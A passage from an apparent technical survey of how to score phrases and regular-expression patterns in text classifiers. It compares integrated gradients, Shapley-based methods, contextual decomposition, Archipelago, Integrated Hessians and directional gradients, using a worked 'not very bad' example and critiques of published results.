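Suppose the small model's logit had an extra term $c \cdot n \cdot v \cdot b$, which is nonzero only when all three words are present. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each word a third of $c$, so summing the word scores gives "very bad" $2c/3$. But if the Shapley calculation treats "very bad" as one player, only two players share the term and each receives $c/2$. With $c = 6$, the phrase gets 4 from this term when word scores are summed and 3 when it is a single player.

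*groupShapley* (2021) calls the summed version "post-grouped", points out that it isn't generally a proper Shapley value for the groups, and gives conditions under which the two versions agree. In a model made of products, as here, they agree whenever every interaction that crosses a phrase boundary involves only two words. Interactions within a phrase make no difference, because the phrase receives their full value in both versions.

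With integrated gradients, summing the word scores gives the same result as scoring the phrase as one unit, for a path on which all the words move at the same rate. If a single variable $s$ moves "very" and "bad" together, the extra term becomes $c \cdot n \cdot s^2$. Dividing this product in proportion to the powers gives $s$ two thirds of it, which equals the sum of the shares for "very" and "bad". The same chain-rule argument justified adding coordinates into tokens.

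It is hard to settle whether a phrase should get more credit for having more words, and the same question arises when a word is split into several tokens. Suppose the tokenizer split "bad" into two pieces that the classifier responded to only together. The +4 interaction between "not" and "bad" would become a product of three inputs, and the two pieces of "bad" would receive a total of 2.67 of it instead of 2, even though the classifier's response to whole words had not changed.

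Papers often add scores without discussing this choice. *TokenShapley* (2025), which traces a language model's answer back to the documents it was given, adds Shapley values over all the tokens in a context sentence and all the tokens in the answer. Linearity justifies adding over answer tokens, since each is a separate output, but it doesn't guarantee that the total over context tokens equals the Shapley value of the sentence as a single unit. The two could differ if the answer requires several words from that sentence together with one from another sentence.

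### Long phrases and opposite signs

Sums of word scores tend to favour long phrases, and means favour short ones. Twenty words that score +0.05 each have a sum of 1, more than a single word that scores +0.9. Adding a neutral word to "very bad" leaves its sum at −1 but shrinks its mean from −0.5 to −0.33. Summing also increases the error, while averaging reduces it. If each word's score has an independent error of about 0.1, the error over 25 words is about 0.5 for the sum and 0.02 for the mean, so a long phrase can get a large sum from errors alone.

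In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) study which sentences of a prompt influenced each sentence of a language model's answer. They average the token scores for each pair of sentences. A long sentence with one decisive word may then score lower than a short sentence with one mildly relevant word. Their simplest perturbation method removes whole sentences instead, so differences between that method and integrated gradients partly reflect the averaging.

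Averaging can hide a real signal almost completely. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) studies a related problem, finding the training documents that influenced a model. In one experiment on artificial data, averaging scores over all of a document's tokens found about 1% of the right documents. Using only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 30%, and also changing the loss function raised it to 100%. For phrases, using only the highest-scoring words would favour longer phrases, because more words give more chances of a high score. A safer check is to compare a phrase's sum with the sums of random phrases of the same length from the same texts.

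Summing can also hide word scores that cancel. A phrase with word scores of +2 and −2 sums to 0, as does a phrase that the classifier ignores. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately distinguishes these cases. For "not very bad", the totals are +2 and −1. Separate totals don't show cancellation within a single word's score, though. The −0.5 for "bad" combines −2.5 and +2, and revealing this requires a method designed to capture interactions.

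Some researchers discard negative scores. If we did this before adding, "not very bad" would score +2, although the logit rises by only 1. Walker and Ewetz replace negative scores with 0 because they multiply scores to follow influence through chains of sentences, and negative values would make the signs flip back and forth. They also rescale the influences on each sentence to add up to 1. In a deletion test on 100 questions with a Qwen model, where lower is better, their perturbation scores reached 0.186 with both steps, 0.212 without the rescaling and 0.214 with neither. The rescaling seems to account for most of the benefit in this test, and their reason for removing negative values doesn't apply to a single classification, which involves no chain of sentences.

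### Why rescaled scores can't be compared

Captum's tutorial divides each text's scores by their L2 norm. In the small model, doing this can reverse the order of scores from different texts.

| Text | Raw scores | Rescaled scores | Raw sum | Rescaled sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bad" | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| "very bad" | −0.5, −2.5 | −0.20, −0.98 | −3 | −1.18 |
| "not very bad" | +2, −0.5, −0.5 | +0.94, −0.24, −0.24 | +1 | +0.47 |

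The raw score for "bad" is more negative in "very bad" than alone, but the rescaled score is slightly less negative. A one-word text always scores +1 or −1 after rescaling, even if the word changed the logit by only 0.01.

The total also depends on the length of the text. If a text has $k$ words with equal positive scores, each score becomes $1/\sqrt{k}$ and the total becomes $\sqrt{k}$. Four such words add up to 2 and a hundred add up to 10, regardless of how much the output changed. The tutorial stores this total as "attribution score", which a reader could easily mistake for the change in output. Anyone who wants smaller numbers can divide the scores of all the texts by the same constant, which keeps phrases comparable and allows averaging over many texts.

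### Sentence scores in *More Than Words*

Zafar and colleagues tested whether scores for whole sentences are more dependable than scores for tokens. They computed sentence scores in two ways. The summed method adds the token scores, while the direct method treats each sentence as one player in SHAP and removes whole sentences at a time. Integrated gradients has only the summed version. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each on three datasets, giving twelve combinations of model and dataset. The datasets were film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, with the Wikipedia task being to detect a promotional tone.

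Their first two tests measured the overlap between two classifiers' top 25% of tokens or sentences. In the first, they trained the same network twice from different random starting weights. The two classifiers made almost the same predictions on the reviews and articles, so a dependable method should rank the same tokens or sentences highly in both. In the second, they compared a trained classifier with an "untrained" one whose final layers had random weights. High overlap is a bad sign in this test because it suggests that the scores don't depend on what the classifier learned. In a third test, they ran SHAP ten times on the same text and model.

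| Combinations out of 12 in which sentences did better than tokens | SHAP, direct | SHAP, summed | Integrated gradients, summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More overlap between two trained models | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Less overlap with the untrained model | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| More overlap between repeated runs | 12 | 3 | – |

For SHAP, sentences look better than tokens on the first two tests, but part of the advantage comes from having fewer things to rank. Film reviews have ten sentences on average, so the top 25% is only two or three of them. With BERT on film reviews, the trained and untrained models had no top sentences in common in 49% of cases, compared with 8% for tokens. But two random choices from ten sentences have none in common 62% of the time if each choice contains two sentences, and 29% if each contains three. Chance could therefore explain the 49%, but not the agreement between the two trained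 models, whose top sentences were identical in 53% of cases. Random choices would match about 2% of the time at most.

The summed scores from integrated gradients did badly on the second test, with more overlap for sentences than for tokens in ten combinations. Length is one possible cause. If long sentences tend to get large sums in any network, they will rank highly whether or not the network has been trained. The test is also imperfect, because the "untrained" model keeps BERT's or RoBERTa's encoder, so some overlap is reasonable. On the Wikipedia articles, one such model made the same predictions as its trained counterpart 97% of the time.

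The third test shows most clearly why the direct method helps. Direct sentence scores were more stable than token scores in all twelve combinations, while summed sentence scores were less stable than token scores in eight. Zafar and colleagues allowed SHAP about 2,070 subsets per text. Ten sentences have only 1,024 possible subsets, so this limit is enough to cover nearly all of them. The average review has 232 words, and the same limit covers only a tiny fraction of their subsets. The resulting token scores are noisy, and adding them up doesn't remove the noise. The Wikipedia articles averaged 117 sentences, far too many to cover every subset, and the direct method's gain in stability was generally smaller there.

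Direct scores also did better when Zafar and colleagues removed the top-scoring sentences one by one until the prediction changed. For BERT on film reviews, they had to remove an average of 61% of the text with direct SHAP scores, 68% with summed SHAP scores and 78% with summed integrated gradients. Direct SHAP required removing less text than summed SHAP in all twelve combinations, by 4 to 17 percentage points. The test somewhat favours direct SHAP, which measures the effect of removing sentences. Summing may also rank longer sentences higher, and removing those uses up more of the text. When single tokens were removed by their SHAP scores, the prediction changed after only 15% of the text was gone, presumably because the important words were scattered over many sentences.

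In the last experiment, paid online workers labeled film reviews as positive or negative and Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. One group saw no highlights, one saw highlighted words and one saw highlighted sentences. The highlights covered 10% of the text, and overly long sentences were cut off.

| Correct labels | No highlights | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 87% | 80% | 84% |
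| Wikipedia articles | 62% | 61% | 65% |

The tests by Zafar and colleagues don't support their conclusion that sentence highlights are significantly easier to understand than word highlights. The difference in accuracy between the two had a p-value of 0.03 for the reviews and 0.10 for the articles, both above the threshold of 0.017 they had set to allow for multiple comparisons. These p-values are probably also too low, because the tests treat 2,150 labels for reviews and 1,950 for articles as independent. Each worker labelled 50 texts, so the labels came from only about 43 and 39 workers. For the reviews, labels were less accurate with either kind of highlight than with none.

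## Scoring a phrase as one unit

In the small model, "not" alone leaves the logit at 0 and "bad" alone lowers it by 2, but "not bad" raises it by 2. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, argue from cases like this that a phrase's importance should not be the sum of its words' scores. They want to know how much a combination adds beyond the separate effects of its parts, which for "not bad" is 2 − (0 − 2) = 4. This difference is always 0 when a phrase's score is the sum of its words' scores.

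Jin and colleagues set two requirements for scoring phrases. Non-additivity means that a phrase's score differs from the sum of its words' scores. Context independence means that the score stays the same whatever text surrounds the phrase. Non-additivity is too strong as written, because the sum is the right score when the classifier doesn't model interactions between words. Context independence suits someone who wants to know how the classifier treats "very bad" in general, but not someone who wants to know what "very bad" contributed to the output for "not very bad".

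A single calculation of integrated gradients also provides a sum for every phrase of consecutive words, of which a 25-word sentence has 325. Completeness makes numerical errors easy to detect. Sums are exact for a phrase that doesn't interact with the rest of the text. In *How does this interaction affect me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) turn this into an axiom, which says that if the output is a sum of separate parts, one for each phrase, every phrase should receive the value of its own part. They note that summed integrated gradients can satisfy it.

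The difficulty therefore comes from words outside the phrase that change its effect, as "not" does in "not very bad". Methods that score phrases directly differ mainly in how they treat those words.

| Method | Surrounding text | "very bad" | Cost | Suitable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed integrated gradients | kept, fades in with the phrase | −1 | usually 20 to 300 gradients for all phrases | differentiable |
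| Contextual decomposition | kept, but its influence is separated out | −3 | about one modified run per phrase | needs rules for each type of layer |
| Sampling and occlusion | nearby words resampled | −3 to +1 | 40 runs per phrase, plus a language model | any |
| Archipelago | removed | −3 | one run per phrase, plus one for the baseline | any |
| Integrated Hessians | kept, fades in with the phrase | −2 | second derivatives along the path | smooth networks |
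| Integrated Directional Gradients | kept, fades in with the phrase | 0.40, marked as negative | same gradients as integrated gradients | differentiable |

### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, developed contextual decomposition for LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word and update a memory at each step. The method runs the whole text through the network but splits every vector $h$ into two parts, $h = \beta + \gamma$. The part $\beta$ comes only from the phrase, and $\gamma$ involves other words. Leaving aside the rules for the constants that layers add, the calculation works like this:

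1. At the embeddings, the words of the phrase go into $\beta$ and all other words into $\gamma$.
2. A layer that computes weighted sums does so separately for $\beta$ and $\gamma$.
3. When the network multiplies two vectors, only the product of their two $\beta$ parts counts for the phrase. The other three products go into $\gamma$.
4. An activation function $\sigma$, such as ReLU, has no exact split. The phrase receives the average of its effect with and without the other words:

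$$\beta' = \tfrac12\big[\sigma(\beta+\gamma)-\sigma(\gamma)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\sigma(\beta)-\sigma(0)\big].$$

5. The final layer's weights, applied to $\beta$, give the phrase's score for each logit.

In the small model, the third step keeps $-2b$ and $-vb$ for "very bad" and drops $4nb$ because "not" is outside the phrase, so the score is −3.

Jin and colleagues object to the fourth step because its result still depends on $\gamma$. Suppose a ReLU receives $\beta = 2$ from the phrase. If the other words contribute $\gamma = -1$, the phrase gets 1.5, but if $\gamma = -3$, it gets 1. The same phrase can therefore have different scores in two texts, even though the method is meant to isolate it.

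Murdoch and colleagues used the method to test whether an LSTM had learned negation. They trained it on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), in which people have rated the sentiment of each phrase as well as the whole sentence. They looked for phrases of fewer than ten words that began with a negation, such as "isn't a bad film" or "isn't very interesting". For each phrase, they subtracted the scores of the negation and the negated part from the score of the whole phrase. In the small model, this gives 1 − 0 − (−3) = 4 for "not very bad", which equals the interaction between "not" and "bad".

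Contextual decomposition gave clearly different interaction scores to negations that made a phrase positive and those that made it negative, while the leave-one-out scores for the two groups overlapped around zero. Murdoch and colleagues show this only in a plot, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

They ran a related test on reviews that contain a long phrase of the opposite sentiment, covering between one and two thirds of the text. One such review praises an actress before criticising her choices. They compared the scores of positive and negative phrases with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and 1 when they don't overlap. The statistic was 0.74 for contextual decomposition, 0.61 for gradient times input, 0.58 for leave-one-out and 0.33 for summed integrated gradients.

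Integrated gradients gave negative sums to 87% of the positive phrases. Part of the reason may be that the sums include interactions with words outside the phrase, so criticism later in a review can lower the score of earlier praise. A baseline that the classifier did not treat as neutral could also have shifted the sums. Murdoch and colleagues used a row of full stops as the baseline, and mention that they had to experiment at length to get reasonable scores.

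### Resampling the surrounding words

Jin and colleagues propose to average a phrase's effect over many different contexts. Their sampling and occlusion method replaces the words near the phrase with alternatives from a language model, which they train on the classifier's own training texts. For each version of the text, it measures how much the output changes when padding replaces the phrase. If $c_k$ is the $k$-th version of the surrounding text, the score is

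$$\phi(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[F(S, c_k) - F(\varnothing, c_k)\big].$$

The experiments used 20 versions of the sentence for each phrase, resampling ten words next to the phrase and leaving more distant words unchanged. Each version takes two runs of the classifier, so scoring a phrase takes 40 runs. A binary parse tree groups the words of a sentence into nested phrases. For a 25-word sentence, the tree contains 49 words and phrases, and scoring all of them takes 1,960 runs.

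If the language model puts "not" in front of "very bad" in a fraction $q$ of the samples, and the other sampled words have no effect, the phrase's score in the small model is $-3 + 4q$. This ranges from −3 if "not" never appears to +1 if it always does. The score therefore depends on the language model as well as the classifier. It also depends partly on the context, because the language model chooses words that fit the rest of the sentence.

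Sampling can also remove contextual decomposition's dependence on one particular $\gamma$. The fourth step of this variant, called sampling and contextual decomposition, averages the phrase's effect on each activation function over the sampled contexts.

For both methods, sampling the nearby words worked much better than replacing them with padding. Resampling more words helped at first and then made little difference. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that words usually don't interact with distant words. That seems reasonable for single sentences from film reviews, but less so for long documents.

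### Scoring the phrase alone

Archipelago, the method that Tsang and colleagues propose, removes the surrounding text altogether. It keeps the phrase $S$, replaces every other word with its baseline, and subtracts the output for a text made entirely of baselines:

$$\phi(S) = F(x_S,\, x'_{\text{rest}}) - F(x').$$

Tsang and colleagues also use "not very bad" as an example, writing an underscore for each missing word. In the small model, "very bad" scores −3 and "not bad" scores +2.

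These are scores for phrases that someone has chosen by hand. Archipelago also has a detector that looks for groups of interacting words, which need not be next to each other. For two words $i$ and $j$ in a context $c$, it computes

$$\delta_{ij}(c) = F(i,j,c) - F(i,c) - F(j,c) + F(c),$$

which is 0 if the two words simply add their effects. The detector squares this number and averages it over two contexts, one with all the other words present and one with all of them missing. It then merges pairs that share a word.

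In the small model, $\delta$ is +4 for the pair "not" and "bad", −1 for "very" and "bad", and 0 for "not" and "very", regardless of context. Since "bad" belongs to both interacting pairs, the detector merges all three words into one group with a score of +1. Used on its own, the detector would not report the −3 or the +2.

Keeping only the strongest pairs avoids such large groups but breaks completeness. With one pair, the groups are "not bad" at +2 and "very" at 0, which add up to 2 instead of 1. Tsang and colleagues prove that completeness holds when the groups include every interaction, but their text examples use only the top three pairs. In a large network, most pairs of words probably interact at least slightly, so a user has to choose between a few very large groups and scores that don't quite add up to the correct total.

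The detector needs 652 different runs for a 25-word sentence, and the number grows roughly with the square of the sentence's length. Both the detector and the scores use only the classifier's outputs, so they work with any type of model.

### How well the scores match sentiment labels

Jin et al. and Tsang et al. both measured how closely phrase scores on SST correlate with people's ratings of the same phrases. Jin et al. left the phrase ratings out of training and scored every phrase in the parse trees. Tsang et al. counted only the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores, but report similar results for other percentages.

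| Correlation with phrase ratings | Jin, BERT | Jin, LSTM | Tsang, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed gradient-based scores | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Removing the phrase from the text | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Phrase alone | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.31 | 0.47 | – |
| Sampling and contextual decomposition | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

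The summed scores come from GradSHAP in the first study and from integrated gradients in the second. On BERT, they do better than contextual decomposition or removing the phrase, and about as well as the sampled version of contextual decomposition. Sampling and occlusion beats the summed scores by about 0.06 in both studies but takes much more computation. On the LSTM, sampling and occlusion does no better than giving the classifier the phrase alone.

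The correlation for the phrase alone rises from 0.49 in the first study to 0.84 in the second, a surprisingly large difference. Counting only extreme scores probably raises correlations, since the one for sampling and occlusion is also higher in the second study, but by much less. The way of hiding the other words may therefore matter a great deal. Tsang and colleagues replaced them with underscores, while Jin and colleagues stopped BERT from attending to them.

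These correlations also favour context-independent scores. People rated the sentiment of each phrase rather than its role in the review, so "very bad" should score negative even after "not". Archipelago's −3 would count as correct and the +1 from removing the phrase as wrong, although both describe the classifier accurately. The test measures plausibility, so a phrase score with a lower correlation may still be faithful.

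### Interactions between pairs of words

Another approach is to score the interactions between words instead of the phrase as a whole. The Shapley interaction index averages $\delta_{ij}$ over all possible contexts, much as a Shapley value averages the effect of one word. In the small model, this gives +4 for "not" and "bad" and −1 for "very" and "bad". The Shapley–Taylor index also assigns the remaining −2 to "bad" alone, so its scores add up to the output of 1.

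The interaction between two words can have a different sign from the phrase they form. "Bad" and "awful" are both negative, but a second negative word often lowers the output less than the first, so their interaction is often positive. Tsang and colleagues consider such scores hard to interpret. In their test, the correlation with the phrase ratings was −0.02 for the Shapley interaction index, 0.29 for the Shapley–Taylor index and 0.13 for Integrated Hessians. The ratings measure the sentiment of the whole phrase, not what combining the words adds. The low correlations are therefore a reason not to read interactions as phrase scores, but they are weak evidence about whether the interactions are right.

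Integrated Hessians, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced, extends integrated gradients to pairs. The integrated-gradients score of a word is itself a function of the input, so the method applies integrated gradients to that score. For two different inputs, the result is

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 F\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

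Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positions along the two paths. The second derivative measures how the slope for one word changes as the other word's value increases. In the small model, this derivative is 4 for "not" and "bad", and the average of $\alpha\beta$ is ¼, so the pair gets 4 × ¼ = 1 in each direction. Each word's own term is its integrated-gradients score minus its terms with all other words.

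| | with "not" | with "very" | with "bad" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | +1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| "very" | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| "bad" | +1 | −0.25 | −1.25 | −0.5 |

The rows add up to the integrated-gradients scores, and the whole table adds up to 1, so completeness still holds. But only half of the 4-point interaction appears between "not" and "bad". The other half is in the words' own terms, +1 in each. Janizek and colleagues interpret a word's own term as its main effect after the method has subtracted all interactions. That interpretation is wrong for "not", whose own term is +1 even though the word has no effect without "bad".

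Adding the terms inside a phrase therefore doesn't isolate the phrase either. The four terms for "very" and "bad" sum to −2. This is closer to −3 than the −1 from summing word scores, but it still includes a quarter of the interaction with "not".

Janizek and colleagues illustrate the method with the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and the method found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence, and most of its interactions were negative, including those between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad". The interactions fit the two predictions and suggest why DistilBERT was more accurate on the dataset (91% compared with 82%). One example doesn't show how often the method finds negation.

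The method covers only pairs of words, so it would spread any effect of three words together over pairs and single words. It also requires a smooth network. ReLU consists of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the bend, where it doesn't exist. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with SoftPlus, a rounded version. This doesn't require retraining, but the method then explains a slightly different network.

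The main advantage of Integrated Hessians is speed with many inputs, because graphics processors can compute second derivatives for many pairs at once. Janizek and colleagues timed several methods on 1,000 samples with a small network. Integrated Hessians was slower than existing methods with five inputs, but it scaled much better. They estimated that even a rough version of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours with 500 inputs.

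### Integrated Directional Gradients

Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021), in *Integrated Directional Gradients*, score nested groups, from single embedding coordinates up through tokens and words to the phrases of a parse tree. For a group $S$, let $z_S$ be the vector that moves only the coordinates in $S$ from their baseline values to their actual values. The method averages the slope in that direction along the usual straight path:

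$$\mathrm{IDG}(S) = \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\cdot\frac{z_S}{\lVert z_S\rVert}\,d\alpha = \frac{\sum_{i\in S}\mathrm{IG}_i}{\lVert z_S\rVert}.$$

A group's directional gradient is, by the definition of integrated gradients, the group's summed integrated-gradients score divided by the distance its embeddings travel. It therefore adds no information about interactions beyond what the sum contains.

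Sikdar and colleagues then take the absolute value and divide it by the total for all groups. They call the result the group's dividend and treat it as the importance of the interaction within the group. The group's final value is its own dividend plus the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it. They show the sign of the directional gradient separately, as a colour.

The dividend doesn't measure interaction in the sense used so far. In the model $F = x_1 + x_2$, the two inputs don't interact. If both go from 0 to 1, the directional gradients are 1 for each input and 1.41 for the pair. The pair still gets a dividend of 0.41, more than either input gets.

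In "not very bad", the groups are each of the three words, the pair "very bad", and the whole phrase. If each word has only one coordinate, "very bad" gets a value of 0.40, marked as negative. The whole phrase gets 1, as every complete text does however strongly the classifier responds to it, so values from different texts are not comparable.

A larger group can never have a lower value than a smaller group inside it. Sikdar and colleagues justify this by treating the inputs as cooperating players, so extra players can't do harm. Negation fits this view poorly, because "not" cancels "bad". The method can show the reversal only through the change of colour.

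Once the gradients are available, scoring all the groups takes little extra computation. The method from Sikdar and colleagues follows the same path as integrated gradients, through the same unfamiliar mixtures of embeddings, although they claim it is the only method in their comparison that avoids inputs unlike the training data.

They examine negation in film and restaurant reviews with BERT and XLNet models, but show only example pictures. They reject numerical tests because, as Sundararajan and colleagues argued, a bad result may not be the attribution method's fault. That is true, but a few well-chosen examples can't replace a test.

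For a master's thesis at the University of Barcelona, *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients*, Ballestero Ribó (2025) trained BERT to separate hate speech from normal posts in HateXplain. This dataset contains Twitter and Gab posts in which annotators marked the words behind their judgement. The classifier was 90.3% accurate on 1,376 test posts. The first column below shows how highly each method ranked the marked words, using only correctly classified hate speech. The other columns show comprehensiveness and sufficiency over a range of thresholds, with sufficiency reversed so that higher is better in every column.

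| | Match with annotators | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional gradients, words | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| SHAP, words | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, words | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Directional gradients, phrases | – | 0.13 | 0.72 |

At the word level, directional gradients were the most plausible and the least faithful. The plausibility result is similar to Zaman and Belinkov's finding that the L2 norm matches human highlights better than the mean. Like the L2 norm, directional gradients discard the sign before combining coordinates, which may explain both results.

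The faithfulness scores depend on how a method ranks the words, but they also favor methods that concentrate their scores on a few words. The thesis expresses each word's score as a share of the total and removes every word whose share reaches a threshold, which it raises from 0 to 1. If 20 words each have a share of 0.05, thresholds above 0.05 remove nothing. If one word has half of the total, every threshold up to 0.5 removes it.

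Ballestero Ribó concludes that phrase scores capture the classifier's behaviour better than word scores, because comprehensiveness rises from 0.08 to 0.13. The same effect complicates this comparison. There are fewer phrases than words, so each tends to have a larger share, and removing one takes out more text. The thesis gives less weight to levels of the parse tree with long phrases, but this may not fully correct the problem. It also doesn't score the same phrases with summed integrated gradients or SHAP. A directional gradient is a rescaled sum of integrated gradients, so a comparison with the plain sum would be most likely to show whether the rescaling and the dividends help.

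## Finding patterns across many texts with regular expressions

A phrase score describes one phrase in one text. Measuring how a classifier treats "not bad" across ten thousand reviews requires a pattern score, which collects the phrase scores for every match of a regular expression. A regular expression is a short code for a set of strings. For example, `not (very )?(good|bad)` matches four phrases, because the question mark makes "very" optional and the vertical bar separates alternatives.

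Summed integrated gradients are convenient for finding patterns with regular expressions because a researcher can store the token scores once, then try any number of expressions without rerunning the classifier.

### From matches to an average

The procedure has six steps:

1. Score every token in every text, using the same output and the same kind of baseline throughout. Keep the raw signed scores, because scores rescaled within each text can't be compared between texts.
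2. Store each token's character offsets, which are the positions in the raw text where the token starts and ends.
3. Run the expression on the raw text and record where each match starts and ends.
4. Find the tokens that share at least one character with the match.
5. Add up the scores of these tokens.
6. Average the sums over all matches, or total them over all texts.

Suppose token $t$ starts at character $s_t$ and ends just before character $e_t$, and match $m$ likewise runs from $s_m$ to $e_m$. With $M$ matches in all, the tokens of a match and the average are

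$$T(m) = \{t : s_t < e_m \text{ and } e_t > s_m\}, \qquad \bar{P} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t\in T(m)} A_t.$$

The offsets are necessary because tokens don't preserve the text exactly. BERT's tokenizer splits "isn't" into three tokens and drops the spaces between words, so an expression written for ordinary text can fail on text rebuilt from tokens.

In "It was not good.", "not" runs from character offset 7 to 10 and "good" from 11 to 15, counting from 0. The expression matches from 7 to 15, so it selects both tokens. The table shows the procedure applied to three short texts with invented scores.

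| Text | Match | Token scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The plot is not very bad." | "not very bad" | +2, −0.5, −0.5 | +1 |
| "It was not good." | "not good" | −1.4, +0.2 | −1.2 |
| "The cast is not bad, but the songs are not very good." | "not bad" | +1.5, −0.7 | +0.8 |
| (same text) | "not very good" | −1.3, −0.2, +0.3 | −1.2 |

The four sums add up to −0.6, so the average per match is −0.15. The average per text is different, −0.2, because the third text contains two matches. Averaging within each text first keeps a review with fifty matches from dominating the result.

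A pattern's average score describes how the classifier responds to the pattern when it occurs, while its total score describes how much the pattern contributes to the outputs for the whole collection. For example, a phrase that scores +2 in each of 5 matches has a total of 10, but one that scores only +0.05 in each of 4,000 matches has a total of 200.

### When matches and tokens don't line up

The expression `not (very )?(good|bad)` also matches the first seven characters of "not badly acted". Suppose "badly" is a single token with a score of −0.8. The rule in step 4 adds the full −0.8, a rule that accepts only complete tokens adds nothing for "badly", and a rule that divides the score evenly among characters adds −0.48. None of these is right, since the attribution method never scored the letters "bad" separately. Writing `\bnot (very )?(good|bad)\b` avoids the problem, because `\b` requires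 the match to start and end at a word boundary.

Some tokenizers attach the space to the word after it, so an expression that ends in a space may also pick up the next word's score. An expression for "not bad" misses "Not bad" at the start of a sentence unless the search ignores case. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so matches beyond that point in a long text have no scores, and counting them as 0 would pull the average towards 0.

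An ordinary search for one expression continues from the end of the last match, so its matches never overlap. But two expressions can match the same words, and adding their scores then counts those words twice. In "not very bad", `very bad` scores −1 and `not (very )?(good|bad)` scores +1. These add up to 0, although the second match covers the whole phrase and the phrase's score is therefore +1. Combining the sets of matched tokens first, and then adding each token's score once, avoids the double counting.

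N-grams are sequences of $n$ consecutive tokens, so those in a list often overlap. A single token with a very high score can raise the scores of six different 6-grams, which then look like six separate findings.

Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, use regular expressions to split a sentence into phrases that don't overlap, such as "the movie", "doesn't serve up" and "lots of laughs". The expressions are part of REAT, their method for explaining recurrent networks such as LSTMs, and match part-of-speech tags instead of words. One describes noun phrases as an optional determiner followed by nouns, which prepositions or conjunctions may link. Another describes groups of verbs with their adverbs and particles. Splitting a sentence this way makes it easier to read, but doesn't collect the same wording across texts.

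Du and colleagues present REAT's phrase scores as an advantage over methods that can only add word scores. However, REAT's phrase scores are also sums. If $h_t$ is the network's state after word $t$, $\alpha_t$ is the share it keeps of the previous state, and $W_c$ holds the final layer's weights for the class, a word's score is

$$S_t = W_c\Big[(h_t - \alpha_t h_{t-1})\prod_{k=t+1}^{T}\alpha_k\Big],$$

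where $T$ is the number of words and vectors multiply entry by entry. When we add the scores of words $q$ to $r$, the states in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=q}^{r} S_t = W_c\Big[\Big(h_r - h_{q-1}\prod_{j=q}^{r}\alpha_j\Big)\prod_{k=r+1}^{T}\alpha_k\Big].$$

The right-hand side is REAT's formula for a phrase. Any advantage REAT has over summed integrated gradients must therefore come from better word scores, not from a better way of combining them.

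### Averages that hide differences

The average of −0.15 in the three-text example doesn't represent any of the four matches. Phrases with "bad" average +0.9 and those with "good" average −1.2, so the expression mixes two patterns with opposite effects. Running the expression separately for each adjective solves the problem here. When the cause is less obvious, the average absolute score can show that phrases affect the classifier's output even though their average is near 0. For these four matches, it is 1.05.

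Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, report both averages for a BERT classifier that detects dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture of children taking cookies. They applied integrated gradients to 48 test transcripts, using five versions of the classifier trained from different random seeds. "Cookies" had an average score of +0.11 but an average absolute score of 0.30, so it often counted against dementia too.

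Pooling scores for a single token has the same drawback, because a token can have several uses. Singh and Chaudhary pooled token scores from two Phi-3 models on 300 prompts that a language model wrote. Many of the prompts came in pairs, with a test-like and an ordinary version of the same task. In one pair, both versions contain the Python expression `sum([2,3,5])`, and the test-like version also has answer options marked [A] to [D]. A pooled score for "[" would average over both uses of the bracket, while the regular expression `\[[A-D]\]` matches only the answer options.

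The words around a match also affect its score. In the small model, "very bad" scores −3 on its own but −1 after "not". If "not" comes before a fraction $q$ of the matches, the average score is $-3 + 2q$. Two collections of reviews can therefore give different averages for the same phrase and classifier. The expression `(?<!not )very bad` matches "very bad" only when "not" doesn't come directly before it, so a researcher can compare these matches with the ones that follow "not".

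Corpus-level scores can also confirm a suspicion about a single text. Du and colleagues found that their network classified a review praising an actor as "talented and terribly charismatic" as negative with 99.97% confidence, and that "terribly" contributed most to the error. They then collected scores for "terrible" and "terribly" over many texts and found that both words consistently counted against a positive label. They suggest that the network had learned only the meaning of "terribly" that is close to "terrible", because its word embeddings were fixed and "terribly" was rare in the training data. The scores support the claim about what the network learned, but they can't show whether the fixed embeddings or the word's rarity was responsible.

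They also grouped REAT's scores by part of speech on the test sentences of SST2. Superlative adverbs such as "most" had the highest median score in all three networks they tested, while nouns had a median near 0. Some nouns could still be important, because a few, such as "masterpiece", could have large scores while most are neutral.

### Rare patterns

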